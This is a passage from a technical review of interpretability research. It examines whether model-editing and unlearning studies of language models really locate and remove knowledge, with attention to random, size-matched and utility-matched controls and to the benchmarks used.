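None of this shows that causal tracing points to the wrong place. The residual stream is a sum, so an edit can outweigh a stored fact without changing it. Suppose layer 17 adds a vector that makes "Paris" more likely. An edit to layer 6 could add a larger one that makes "Rome" more likely, and the model would answer "Rome" with layer 17 unchanged. Hase and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. They still think causal tracing reveals where the model carries factual information, and they credit it with drawing attention to the subject's last token, where ROME does work better.

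Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a more surprising way for an edit to work. Inside an MLP block, let $u$ be a direction that differs between two prompts, A and B, but has no effect on the block's output. Let $w$ be a dormant direction, one that could change the answer but has the same value on both prompts. Now copy the activation along $(u+w)/\sqrt2$ from A into B. If $a_u$ and $b_u$ are the two prompts' values along $u$, the activation changes by

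$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a_u - b_u)(u + w)$$

The part along $u$ has no effect, but the part along $w$ changes the answer. The experiment therefore appears to have found where the model represents the difference between A and B, even though the model never used $w$ to represent it. Makelov and colleagues show that copying along one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit like ROME's. A ROME edit could therefore work by activating a dormant direction like $w$ in a block that never stored the fact.

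Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, compared chosen locations with random ones, though they studied truthfulness instead of single facts. An earlier method had picked 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B because their activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Shifting these heads' outputs made the model's answers more truthful. With the same simple method, the chosen heads outperformed 16 random sets of the same size ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), which is strong evidence by the standard of a size-matched control.

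Wang and Veitch then used the same question-and-answer data to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Edits to the random heads worked about as well as edits to the chosen ones, and both nearly matched edits trained across all the heads. When they trained edits for 24 single heads picked at random, five were just as effective, and none of them had stood out in the original search. The first comparison had favoured the chosen heads because the simple method computes its shift from the same activations that the search used, so it works badly on any head that scored poorly in that search.

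A random-location control is therefore fair only if each location gets the best edit possible there. ROME nearly meets this condition because it optimises $v_*$ separately for each location.

### Facts or word patterns?

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) questioned whether these methods find knowledge. They ran the knowledge-neuron search in BERT on grammar, using pairs such as "those horses" and "that horses". The search found one neuron for nearly all the singular cases and another for all the plural ones. These neurons were in the same upper layers as the neurons for facts and about as easy to locate.

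Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words such as "these" and "several" less probable, but it also affected "scattered", which isn't a plural word but tends to appear before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons hold patterns of which words go together. They also found that zeroing the neurons reversed the model's choice between the right and wrong word in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, they cite earlier tests in which knowledge-neuron edits succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time. We would expect weak effects if the final decision involves much more of the network, although backup components could also hide a neuron's importance.

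ROME changes answers far more reliably, but the changes can be narrow. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. The first failure is a known limit, since Meng and colleagues had already said that ROME edits a fact in only one direction. Neither failure is direct evidence about where facts are stored, because an edit could reach the right place and still change too little there.

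Niu and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing, but disagree with their suggestion that understanding a model's mechanisms may not help with editing it. They attribute the poor results so far to the focus on MLP weights, and expect better results from studying whole circuits, including attention.

### Neurons for whole capabilities

Huang and colleagues conclude that individual facts have no location but capabilities do. They averaged attribution scores over a whole dataset and kept the neurons with extreme averages, about 0.1% to 0.3% of the total, which they call commonality neurons. When they split GSM8K's word problems in half and searched Llama 2 7B for these neurons using each half separately, the two sets overlapped by 96.42%.

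That overlap shows that the search is consistent, but neurons that matter for every kind of text would also turn up in both halves. To control for this, Huang and colleagues erased a random set of neurons of the same size. In Llama 2 7B, erasing the neurons found with an emotion-recognition test lowered accuracy on that test from 17.6% to 3.4%, while erasing random neurons lowered it to 17.5%. Like other size-matched controls, this one can't rule out that the located neurons matter for every kind of text.

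Their own cross-task results suggest that many of them are. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, after erasing each set:

| Neurons erased | Emotion | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found with word problems | −16 | −37 | −4.2 |
| Found with emotion | −14 | −36 | −5.8 |
| Found with code | −16 | −2.6 | −8 |

Erasing the "mathematics" neurons harmed both tests of sentiment as much as erasing the "emotion" neurons. The emotion scores were close to zero in all three cases, so they could hardly have differed. The film-review scores had more room to fall, and erasing the code neurons did them little harm, so the damage isn't entirely general. But the experiment could not show a specific loss for mathematics, because the model scored 0.00% on the word problems before any erasure.

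Training only the located neurons raised the word-problem score to about 25%, which seems to be better evidence, but training the emotion neurons on the emotion data also raised it by 24 points. Huang and colleagues say that their version of the task requires some skill with multiple choice. If the questions had four options, guessing would score 25%, and the training may have taught the model only to answer in the right format.

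A stricter test would erase only the neurons that aren't shared by several datasets (about 40% of those for mathematics and emotion are shared). As a control, it could erase other neurons with equally high attribution scores on unrelated text. Until someone runs this test, the result is good evidence that the neurons are influential but weak evidence that they belong to a particular capability.

### Edits that leak

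ROME's formula shows why an edit can affect more than its target. For any other key $k$, the output of the matrix changes by

$$(v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

The edited subject receives all of the new answer, a subject with a similar key receives part of it, and a subject with a very different key receives almost none.

A prompt that mentions the edited subject also brings in the full change, even if its question is about something else. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that they had edited to place the Louvre in Rome. When the prompt mentioned the Louvre, the model also said that Obama was born in Rome. They tested this by putting a statement of the edit in front of CounterFact's questions about similar subjects. The table shows how often GPT-J preferred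 the right answer after a single edit:

| | Question alone | Edit stated first |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 83% | 63% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

The unedited model is the control. Its score fell by 20 points when a false statement came before the question, so only the difference between the edited and unedited models' scores is due to editing. ROME scored 4 points below the unedited model on the original questions and 30 points below it on the new ones. Fine-tuning affected unrelated facts less, but it also generalised less well to new wordings.

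Recent studies have found problems with the tests themselves. In teacher forcing, the tester feeds the model the correct answer word by word and checks its prediction of each next word. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that every editing method scores lower when the model has to write the answer unaided, and that the weakest methods drop most. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) gives scores for an unedited Llama 3 8B on questions that editing is not supposed to affect. On about half of them, the model scored 0.0% by one measure and 81.2% by another. An edited model's score is therefore weak evidence about damage without the unedited model's score on the same measure.

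### Edits that break the model

In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that a single edit can destroy a model. They applied ROME edits from CounterFact, which has 21,919 records, and restored the original model after each one. Perplexity rose above 1,000 for 77 of the edits to GPT-2 XL, 85 to GPT-J and 21 to Llama 2 7B. The worst edit raised GPT-J's perplexity from 50 to about 184,000 and cut its accuracy on a two-choice test of physical common sense from 75% to 52%.

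The usual check for side effects is locality, which measures whether answers to unrelated questions stay the same, and it can completely miss general damage to a model. Editing GPT-2 XL to name Microsoft as the maker of Motion, an Apple product, raised its perplexity from 68 to 6,275, but the edit had a perfect locality score. An edit about Vanderbilt University had a locality score of zero but left perplexity and common-sense performance unchanged. Because locality is tested with a few short questions, it is a poor cross-task control when the damage may be general.

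Yang and colleagues then applied 107 edits in a row to each model, using either the difficult edits that had caused collapse or ordinary ones. With the difficult edits, nearly every combination of method and model collapsed within 60 edits. With ordinary edits, ROME raised Llama 2's perplexity from 37.25 to 37.5, while MEMIT raised it to 99.8.

Defenders of ROME reply that sudden collapse is a fixable fault in the method. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) separates "disabling edits", which break a model at once, from the gradual decline it predicts for any long series of edits. According to *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025), an analysis by Gupta and colleagues traced collapse partly to ROME's use of two different kinds of key. The denominator in ROME's update formula is always positive when both keys in it are the same. If they were of different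 kinds, it could come close to zero and make the update enormous, which may explain the collapse. Yang and colleagues did find much larger weight changes in a collapsed model than in a stable one.

Gradual decline has been harder to prevent. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 8B in rounds of 100. Both the edits and the model's general abilities held up for about ten rounds, then deteriorated quickly, and were almost gone after 20. Performance also eventually declined with methods designed for long series of edits, including AlphaEdit.

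Zhang and colleagues explain this with singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into pairs of input and output directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix links them. They added random noise of equal total size to each of ten groups of these directions. Noise in the strongest groups sharply reduced performance on language tests, while noise in the weakest had almost no effect. This norm-matched control is imperfect. Because each group has an equal share of the total strength, the strongest group contains the fewest directions, and each of them receives more noise.

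Their remedy is better evidence. It deletes any part of an edit that touches the strongest directions and keeps the rest. With this filter, MEMIT still had a success rate of 83.45% on one benchmark after 10,000 edits to Llama 3, and Zhang and colleagues tested the approach on series of up to 20,000 edits. Much of the general damage from changing facts is therefore avoidable. The result also fits the idea that edits override facts, since new answers take hold even when the filter keeps edits out of the directions the model relies on most.

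## How do unlearning studies tell lost knowledge from a weakened model?

Unlearning studies depend even more on their controls than editing studies do. A successful edit makes a model give one particular new answer, which a merely damaged model is unlikely to produce, but unlearning has no such answer to check for.

### Forget set, retain set and retrained model

Researchers usually check that a model's score falls on questions about the forget set but holds on the retain set and on a general benchmark such as MMLU. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 72 unlearning papers from that year and found that 82% used forget and retain sets.

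These scores don't show how far the forget score should fall. A better reference is a model trained from scratch without the forget data. It lacks that knowledge but is otherwise undamaged, and it may still work out some answers from related things it has learned. An unlearned model that does worse than the retrained model on the forget set has lost more than it learned from the forget data. But retraining a large model is very expensive, and outsiders seldom have the training data.

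TOFU is a benchmark of 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors, make it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of them, and compare it with a copy fine-tuned only on the others. As *CALIBURN* (2026) explains, TOFU's "forget quality" is a p-value for the difference between the two models, and a value above 0.05 counts as success. This standard is generous because a small test can easily miss a real difference. "Model utility" is the harmonic mean of nine scores on the remaining authors, real authors and world facts. One very low score reduces a harmonic mean much more than an ordinary average. For example, if eight scores are 0.6 and one is 0.06, the harmonic mean is 0.30 and the ordinary average is 0.54.

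WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, has no reference model trained without that knowledge, because models pick it up in ordinary pretraining. Its 1,273 biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry questions each have four options, so researchers aim for a score of about 25%, which is what guessing would give. That target may be too low, because a model retrained without the texts that WMDP supplies for unlearning could probably still answer many of the questions. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether the correct answers share any long keyword with those texts. Only 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers did, compared with 92.9% for biology, and many of the matches were coincidences.

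### How gradient difference pulls on a model

The standard baseline, gradient difference, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set:

$$\min_\theta \; -L_F(\theta) + \lambda L_R(\theta)$$

$L_F$ and $L_R$ are the average losses on the two sets, and $\lambda$ sets how much the retain set counts. A training step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(\nabla L_F - \lambda\nabla L_R)$$

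The first term makes the forget set less probable, and the second makes the retain set more probable. For any other text $Q$, the loss changes by about

$$\Delta L_Q \approx \eta\,(\nabla L_Q\cdot\nabla L_F - \lambda\,\nabla L_Q\cdot\nabla L_R)$$

The model therefore gets worse on text whose gradient resembles that of the forget set, unless the retain set contains something similar enough to protect it. For example, a harmless paragraph about vaccines shares many words and facts with a hazardous one about viruses, and a retain set of general encyclopedia articles does little to protect the harmless one. This is why unlearning tends to damage knowledge close to the target first.

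The two terms are also badly matched, because the forget loss can rise without limit while the retain loss can't fall below zero. If the model gives a forget-set token probability $p$, the gradient on that token's logit is proportional to $1-p$, so it is strongest once the model has stopped predicting the token. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied gradient difference to Llama-3.1-8B and saw perplexity on the forget texts rise by a factor of about $10^{72}$, a loss increase of 166 nats per token. Guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 128,000 tokens would give a loss of only 12 nats. Perplexity on encyclopedia text rose about a hundredfold. A variant called weighted gradient ascent multiplies each token's loss by $p^\alpha$, so the gradient shrinks as $p$ approaches zero.

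### What an average over 57 subjects hides

MMLU pools about 14,000 questions on 57 subjects, and some recent work, such as *ICCU* (2026), still uses the pooled score to detect collateral damage. That score can hide a large loss in a single subject, as it did for RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). RMU trains a model so that its activations on hazardous text move in a random direction while those on harmless text stay the same. In the original results, which Thaker and colleagues reprint, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP biology score from 63.7% to 31.2% and its MMLU score only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Within MMLU, however, virology fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the guessing rate, and computer security fell from 65% to 45%. If all subjects counted equally, the drop in virology would lower the overall score by less than half a point.

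A near-neighbour test measures accuracy separately on subjects close to the unlearned ones. Ataee and Triantafillou compared WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions with MMLU's questions on virology, college biology and computer security. The table shows the accuracy Llama-3.1-8B lost, as a percentage of its original accuracy. NPO (negative preference optimisation) is a gentler variant of gradient ascent.

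| Method | Hazardous questions | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 48.4% | 27.9% |
| Adaptive RMU | 53.9% | 49.2% |
| NPO | 29.4% | 16.4% |
| Gradient difference | 55.1% | 59.0% |

Gradient difference reduced the model to guessing on both sets, so its falls of 55% and 59% are roughly the largest possible. Measured against those limits, RMU removed about 88% of the model's advantage over guessing on hazardous questions and 47% on neighbouring subjects, while NPO removed 53% and 28%. RMU caused larger losses but was no more selective in proportion, since with both methods the loss on hazardous questions was about 1.9 times the loss on neighbouring subjects.

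A model retrained without the hazardous texts might also know less virology, so losses on neighbouring subjects aren't all collateral damage. But such a model wouldn't be reduced to guessing on every subject. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) reports biology results in which gradient difference, NPO and RMU all scored between 24% and 25% on WMDP, and between 23% and 27% on MMLU and the neighbouring subjects. The paper's own method scored 27.3% on WMDP, which is slightly worse, but kept 56.5% on MMLU and 63.9% on the neighbouring subjects. Ranking the methods by WMDP alone would therefore favour the three that did the most general damage.

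In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how much unlearning harms a model's knowledge at many distances from the target topic. They took 584 topics from WMDP's biology questions, ranked the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to each topic, and had a language model write 352,961 questions about the articles. For influenza B virus, the closest articles are about other flu viruses, those ranked between 250 and 500 include herd immunity, and those beyond 500 are unrelated. All eight methods tested on Llama 3 8B did the most harm near the target. With most methods the harm faded with distance, but with gradient difference it persisted at every distance. Earlier tests of the same methods on MMLU had found little loss.

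One flaw in these questions is that the right answer is B or C 82% of the time. A damaged model that always answered C would score 44%, and one that always answered D would score 8%. Rinberg and colleagues point out that every model answers the same questions, but this removes the bias only if unlearning doesn't change which letter a model favours.

Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage to written answers. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) wrote open-ended questions around keywords from WMDP's biology texts and discarded any that those texts could answer. On the remaining 105, a language model judge gave the original Zephyr-7B an average of 7.8 out of 10 and the RMU version 4.5. The RMU version got the lowest mark on 45.7% of its answers, although its MMLU score had fallen by only about one point.

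Ko and colleagues also trained a second model to search for questions that the unlearned model would fail. The unlearned model got the lowest mark on 98.7% of these questions, although the original model answered them well. This proves that there are gaps in what the unlearned model can answer, but not how common they are, because the search kept only failures. Running the same search on a model with harmless fine-tuning would show how many gaps result from changing the weights at all.

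Tests with more varied questions can reveal that an unlearning method caused less forgetting and more damage than narrower tests suggested. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) found this for every method it tested when it replaced an older evaluation with a more varied one.

### Comparing methods at equal utility

Most unlearning methods can make a model forget more if the researcher accepts more damage. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) found that raising the learning rate generally lowered the forget score while destroying the model's usefulness. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024) reports that in the first NeurIPS unlearning competition, the entry with the best forgetting score had deleted 99% of the model's weights and lost the most once the organisers counted utility.

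The remedy is to tune each method until the models have the same general score, and only then compare forgetting. In this invented example, the intact model scores 60% on both tests:

| | General score | Forget score |
|---|---|---|
| Method A, default setting | 45% | 28% |
| Method B, default setting | 58% | 40% |
| Method A, weaker setting | 58% | 50% |

At the default settings, unlearning method A seems to remove more of the target knowledge than method B. But when both models score 58% on the general test, B's forget score is 10 points lower. A had seemed more effective only because it weakened the whole model.

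Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, found a cheap way to do the tuning, which is to mix the weights from before and after unlearning:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

These studies pick the largest $\alpha$ that preserves a chosen share of the retain score. *GRU* (2025) uses 85%, 90% and 95%. They measure memory by extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete by itself. Llama 2 7B's extraction strength before unlearning was 0.77 on the 5% of TOFU's fictitious authors that it was supposed to forget.

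Plain gradient ascent cut the score for the authors to be forgotten nearly to zero, further than NPO did, but it also cut the score for the retained authors nearly to zero. After the mixing, the ranking reversed, with a forget score of 0.70 for gradient ascent and 0.11 for NPO. Gradient ascent kept 94% of its retain score and NPO kept only 87%, so some of NPO's lead may still reflect greater damage. When only 1% of the authors were to be forgotten, gradient ascent still had the lower forget score after the mixing, 0.13 to NPO's 0.25.

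The result also depends on which score the researcher equalises. Two methods with equal MMLU scores can reduce performance on virology by very different amounts, so matching on subjects close to the forgotten one is stricter. As with selective pruning, comparing methods at equal utility only ranks them. Researchers would still need a loss-matched control to show how much of the forgetting is generic damage.

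### When subjects share the same machinery

Collateral damage may depend on the model as well as the method. If a network represents biology and medicine with largely the same features, which researchers call entanglement, disrupting one will disrupt the other. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt tested this idea in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (September 2026) by varying the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods fixed.

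In one study, researchers trained six transformers with 254 million parameters each on English Wikipedia. Biology articles, 3.7% of the text, were the forget set. Medicine, chemistry and earth science were the neighbours, and everything else was the retain set. In each layer, the researchers reserved one of the 32 heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons for biology. During a special phase of training, biology articles updated only these reserved parts, which were turned off for a random tenth of the other articles. The phase took up the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training, depending on the model. The longer it lasted, the more the model's final activations for biology differed from those for other subjects, with the biggest change between 40% and 60%.

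Wybitul and colleagues then ran three unlearning methods on every model and compared the harm to the retain set once the forget loss had risen by 0.4 nats. With weighted gradient ascent and RMU, the harm in the least entangled models was about a quarter of that in the most entangled one. With the third method, which pushes the weights away from their old values while training on the retain set, the harm was lower by a factor of only 1.3, and the error ranges overlapped. All three methods harmed neighbouring subjects more than the retain set. This harm was also smaller in less entangled models with weighted gradient ascent and the third method, but the results for RMU were unclear.

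The study also stopped each unlearning run soon after its forget loss passed that of a model retrained without biology articles, on the grounds that any further rise would reflect damage to the model rather than loss of biology knowledge.

This is good evidence that the same method can be more precise on one model than on another, at least for small models. It is weaker evidence about entanglement, because the special phase also concentrated biology in a few components, which might by itself make biology easier to remove. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed other properties too.

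### Hidden or removed?

A model that fails only the questions it was meant to forget may still have the knowledge. Thaker and colleagues used the TOFU benchmark to show that a benchmark score is weak evidence about a model's weights. They left the weights unchanged and added a filter that refuses whenever a forgotten author's name appears in the question or answer. The filtered model refused at least 99.7% of the forget questions and answered all the retain questions correctly.

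They also replaced one wrong option in each harmless MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in the texts to be forgotten. The original Zephyr-7B mostly improved, presumably because the option was easy to rule out. The RMU version's overall accuracy fell by about 28 points, to nearly the guessing rate. It could answer the same questions without the term, so it hadn't lost the knowledge they test. *BLUR* (2025) used a later version of this test and found that accuracy fell from 61% to 50% with RMU but hardly changed with gradient ascent or NPO. RMU's low score on WMDP may therefore be partly a reaction to hazardous words.

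*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether knowledge remains in a model's weights after unlearning. The researchers projected parameter vectors onto the vocabulary to see which words each vector promotes, and kept the vectors that clearly encode one concept. These form the ConceptVectors benchmark, which covers hundreds of concepts in two open models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed the vectors and mostly suppressed their use during inference. Directly ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made it harder for attackers to recover.

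An unchanged vector is better evidence of suppression than a behavioural score, though it doesn't prove that the model can still use the vector. A large internal change doesn't prove removal either. Ataee and Triantafillou measured how much unlearning changed the sensitivity of the loss to each weight, both on the forget set and on neighbouring subjects. Across 12 methods, the difference between these two changes had almost no correlation with the difference in accuracy ($r = -0.13$).

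Light retraining is a more practical test. If content returns after a little further training, it was hidden, not removed. Ataee and Triantafillou gave their unlearned Llama models the same small amount of retraining. Accuracy on the hazardous questions rose by 27 points for the RMU model and 30 for the adaptive RMU model, about as much as each had lost. The models unlearned with gradient ascent and gradient difference recovered at most 1.2 points. Failure to relearn is evidence of removal only if the model otherwise works, and these two methods had caused their models to collapse.

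Retraining can also teach the content again, so researchers should give the same training to a model that never learned it and compare the two. Retraining on unrelated material makes this less likely. Ko and colleagues took a model that had stopped giving harmful answers and retrained it only on harmless questions it had begun to fail. The share of harmful answers to the forget prompts rose from zero to 10% with one training objective and to 90% with another. The harmless questions are unlikely to have taught the model those answers, though part of the increase may come from the model refusing less often.

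A capability that comes back this easily can't be attributed to the weights that unlearning changed. RMU normally changes MLP weights in only three adjacent layers, but that doesn't show that these layers held the hazardous knowledge. The knowledge survived, either in other weights or in the changed weights, which were only slightly disturbed. The new weights may have just kept it from reaching the output, much as an edit in one layer can override a fact stored in another. Even if the knowledge stays lost and the model otherwise works normally, this is only weak evidence that the changed weights held it until researchers have confined the same unlearning to other parameters and found that it works less well there.

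## Does unlearning work better on located parameters than on random ones?

Many unlearning methods first search for the parameters that seem to hold the unwanted knowledge and then train only those. If the search has found the right parameters, the same training should work less well on a random set of the same size. This comparison is the size-matched control again, with training in place of ablation.

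### A fair random set

Let the mask $m$ have a 1 for every weight that may change and a 0 for every other weight. Each training step then changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,(m\odot\nabla L)$$

where $L$ is the unlearning objective, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The researcher trains one copy of the model with the located mask and others with random masks. The copies can then differ in how much they forget, how much else they retain, and whether the forgotten material returns after light retraining.

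*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) used this design on a model that had to forget one class of its training data. It compared a mask of the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set, a random mask of the same size, and no mask, keeping everything else the same. The paper concludes that the choice of weights does not explain the forgetting.

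A random mask should draw on the same parts of the model as the mask it is compared with, as well as match it in size. *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (2026) deals with the reverse problem, keeping a model from forgetting old tasks as it learns new ones. At first, a gradient-based mask and a random one allowed about the same amount of forgetting (0.437 and 0.428 on the paper's scale). But the random mask included weights from both kinds of matrix being trained, while the gradient mask included only one kind. When the random mask was restricted to that kind, it allowed less forgetting than the gradient mask in all seven runs.

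The learning rate also has to be tuned for each mask. Located weights often have larger gradients, so a rate that works for them may barely change the model when only random weights are trained.

### Where a model looks facts up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) report some of the best evidence for localisation in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They distinguish components that retrieve a fact from components that turn it into an answer. When a model reads an athlete's name, early MLP blocks add information about the athlete's sport to the residual stream, and later components use it to output "basketball".

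Guo and colleagues located the lookup blocks in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B by training probes, simple classifiers that predict the sport from the model's activations. They chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma 7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models. Causal tracing and a faster approximation of it, attribution patching, mostly identified later layers. Guo and colleagues expected that training those later layers would leave the fact in the residual stream, where the model could still reach it another way.

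They gave the lookup, tracing and random sets the same number of parameters. In one task, the model had to forget which sport basketball players play and remember it for everyone else:

| Parameters trained | Forget score | Retain score | Forget score, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup blocks | 0.2% | 99.5% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 99.8% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
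| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0% | 99.4% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| All parameters | 0.0% | 98.5% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

The random components may have performed poorly only because their learning rate was wrong. Guo and colleagues found that the best rate depended heavily on which components they trained, but they tuned it only for the lookup blocks, causal tracing and all parameters. They trained the random components at the rate chosen for causal tracing, which also left some of the knowledge in place. Training all the parameters is a better-tuned comparison, and its multiple-choice score is much closer to that of the lookup blocks.

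This task is also easy to pass without forgetting anything about individual players. The answer to every question in the forget set is "basketball", and no question in the retain set has that answer, so a model that never answered "basketball" would get a perfect result. Guessing among four sports would give a score of 25%, so the score of 11.0% suggests that the model is avoiding that answer to some extent.

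A second task avoids the problem. Guo and colleagues trained the models to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes and the right one for the others. With the original wording, every choice of parameters worked about equally well. With multiple-choice questions, the edits to lookup blocks carried over best, with a lead of more than 40%. A random set of MLP blocks with the same size and learning rate did worse than the lookup blocks, which is good evidence that the choice of blocks affects how well an edit generalises.

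The evidence on durability is weaker. Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the right answers for half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited with causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the lost accuracy, compared with about 20% for models edited at the lookup blocks. But editing random components, random MLP blocks or the full set of parameters worked about as well as editing the lookup blocks. Edits located by causal tracing were therefore less durable than edits to random components, while edits to the lookup blocks were at most slightly more durable.

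Probing gave similar results. The original sport could still be decoded from early layers almost perfectly after edits based on causal tracing, but mostly not after edits to lookup blocks. However, changing a late layer can't affect the activations of earlier ones, so much of this difference is due to where the edits were made. In Gemma 2 9B, editing random MLP blocks also worked about as well as editing lookup blocks by this measure.

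### Popular search methods against chance

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tuned the learning rate separately for each set. They worked with value vectors, which are the vectors that single MLP neurons write to the residual stream. Three methods ranked these vectors by their relevance to 10% of TOFU's invented authors:

- Activations favours vectors that contribute most when the model reads the text.
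- MemFlex looks for large gradients on the forget set that point in a different direction from those on the retain set.
- WAGLE estimates how much each weight contributes to forgetting and subtracts a penalty for harm to the retain set.

Lee and colleagues applied NPO to each method's top 10% of vectors and to a random 10%. They then mixed the weights from before and after unlearning in 21 proportions to compare the methods at many levels of forgetting. They used two measures, and higher is better for both. The first, the trade-off score, is the area under the resulting curve of retention against forgetting. The second is the logarithm of TOFU's forget quality at the point where the model keeps 95% of its utility.

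| Vectors trained | Llama 3.1 8B: trade-off | Llama 3.1 8B: forget quality | OLMo 2 7B: trade-off | OLMo 2 7B: forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

The random vectors ranked first in every column. They needed a learning rate six times that of the vectors chosen by Activations or WAGLE. This makes it more likely that the random components in *Mechanistic Unlearning* failed because their learning rate was too low. No method came close to TOFU's own threshold for success, a p-value of 0.05, whose logarithm is about −1.3 in base 10 or −3 in base e.

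Some of the margins are small, and in two follow-up tests WAGLE had a slightly better trade-off score than random vectors but worse forget quality. Lee and colleagues also tried WAGLE's original procedure, which selects 80% of individual weights. Random weights did better on both measures, but this is a weak test because a random 80% of the weights includes about 80% of those WAGLE picked.

In *CLUE*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) did report clear gains from a more elaborate method. They traced one circuit for the forget set and another for the retain set, then translated both into a logical formula. A solver used the formula to separate neurons that matter only for the forget set from "conflict" neurons that matter for both. The team first trained the forget-only neurons to forget, then trained the conflict neurons to forget and retain at the same time.

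In one test of CLUE, the forget set was WMDP's cybersecurity questions and the retain set was a sentiment task. CLUE lowered accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 55.5% to 26.7%, while training all parameters with the same objective lowered it to 32.8%. Accuracy on the sentiment task was 91.0% with CLUE and 63.2% with unrestricted training. But CLUE changed about 58% of the parameters, while the main comparison methods, unrestricted training and other search methods, changed 76% to 100%. Changing fewer parameters may be enough to protect the retain set, regardless of which ones are changed. Training a random 58% of the parameters in the same two stages would test this.

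Both methods also made the model much worse, on average, at tasks outside the retain set. The average score over a range of unrelated tasks fell from 62.4% to 38.8% with CLUE and to 35.2% with unrestricted training. CLUE did less damage, but with drops this large it's hard to tell how much of the forgetting was specific to the targeted knowledge.

### Planting knowledge in a known place

If unlearning works as well on random parameters as on located ones, either the search failed to find the right parameters or finding them doesn't help. Tests on ordinary models can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody knows where those models store a given fact. Checking one search method against another doesn't solve this, because it shows only whether the two agree.

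Researchers can get around this by choosing the location first. They freeze most of a model's weights and train the rest on something new, so they know which weights changed to learn it.

Chang, Thomason and Jia built an early test of this kind in 2024. For their INJ benchmark, they picked a share of the neurons in each layer and made the model memorise passages by training only those neurons. A localisation method scored well if it found those neurons. For their second benchmark, DEL, they used passages that a model had memorised in ordinary training. They removed the neurons that each method located and measured the effect on the target passage and on other memorised passages.

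According to *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024), results on the two benchmarks were positively correlated, and integrated gradients and two pruning-based methods located neurons well. Yet on the DEL benchmark, every method had trouble erasing the target without harming other passages. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) concludes from these results that the neurons behind different memories are intertwined. The other passages served as a cross-task control, which showed that a method can find neurons that matter for a passage without finding any that are specific to it.

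INJ tested search methods, not unlearning. Lee and colleagues connected the two in a second experiment:

1. They trained a model on TOFU's retain set alone. This is the reference that unlearning should reproduce.
2. They chose 10% of the value vectors at random and taught the model the forget set by changing only those.
3. They ran unlearning on the same 10%, the true location.
4. They ran it again on a different random 10%.

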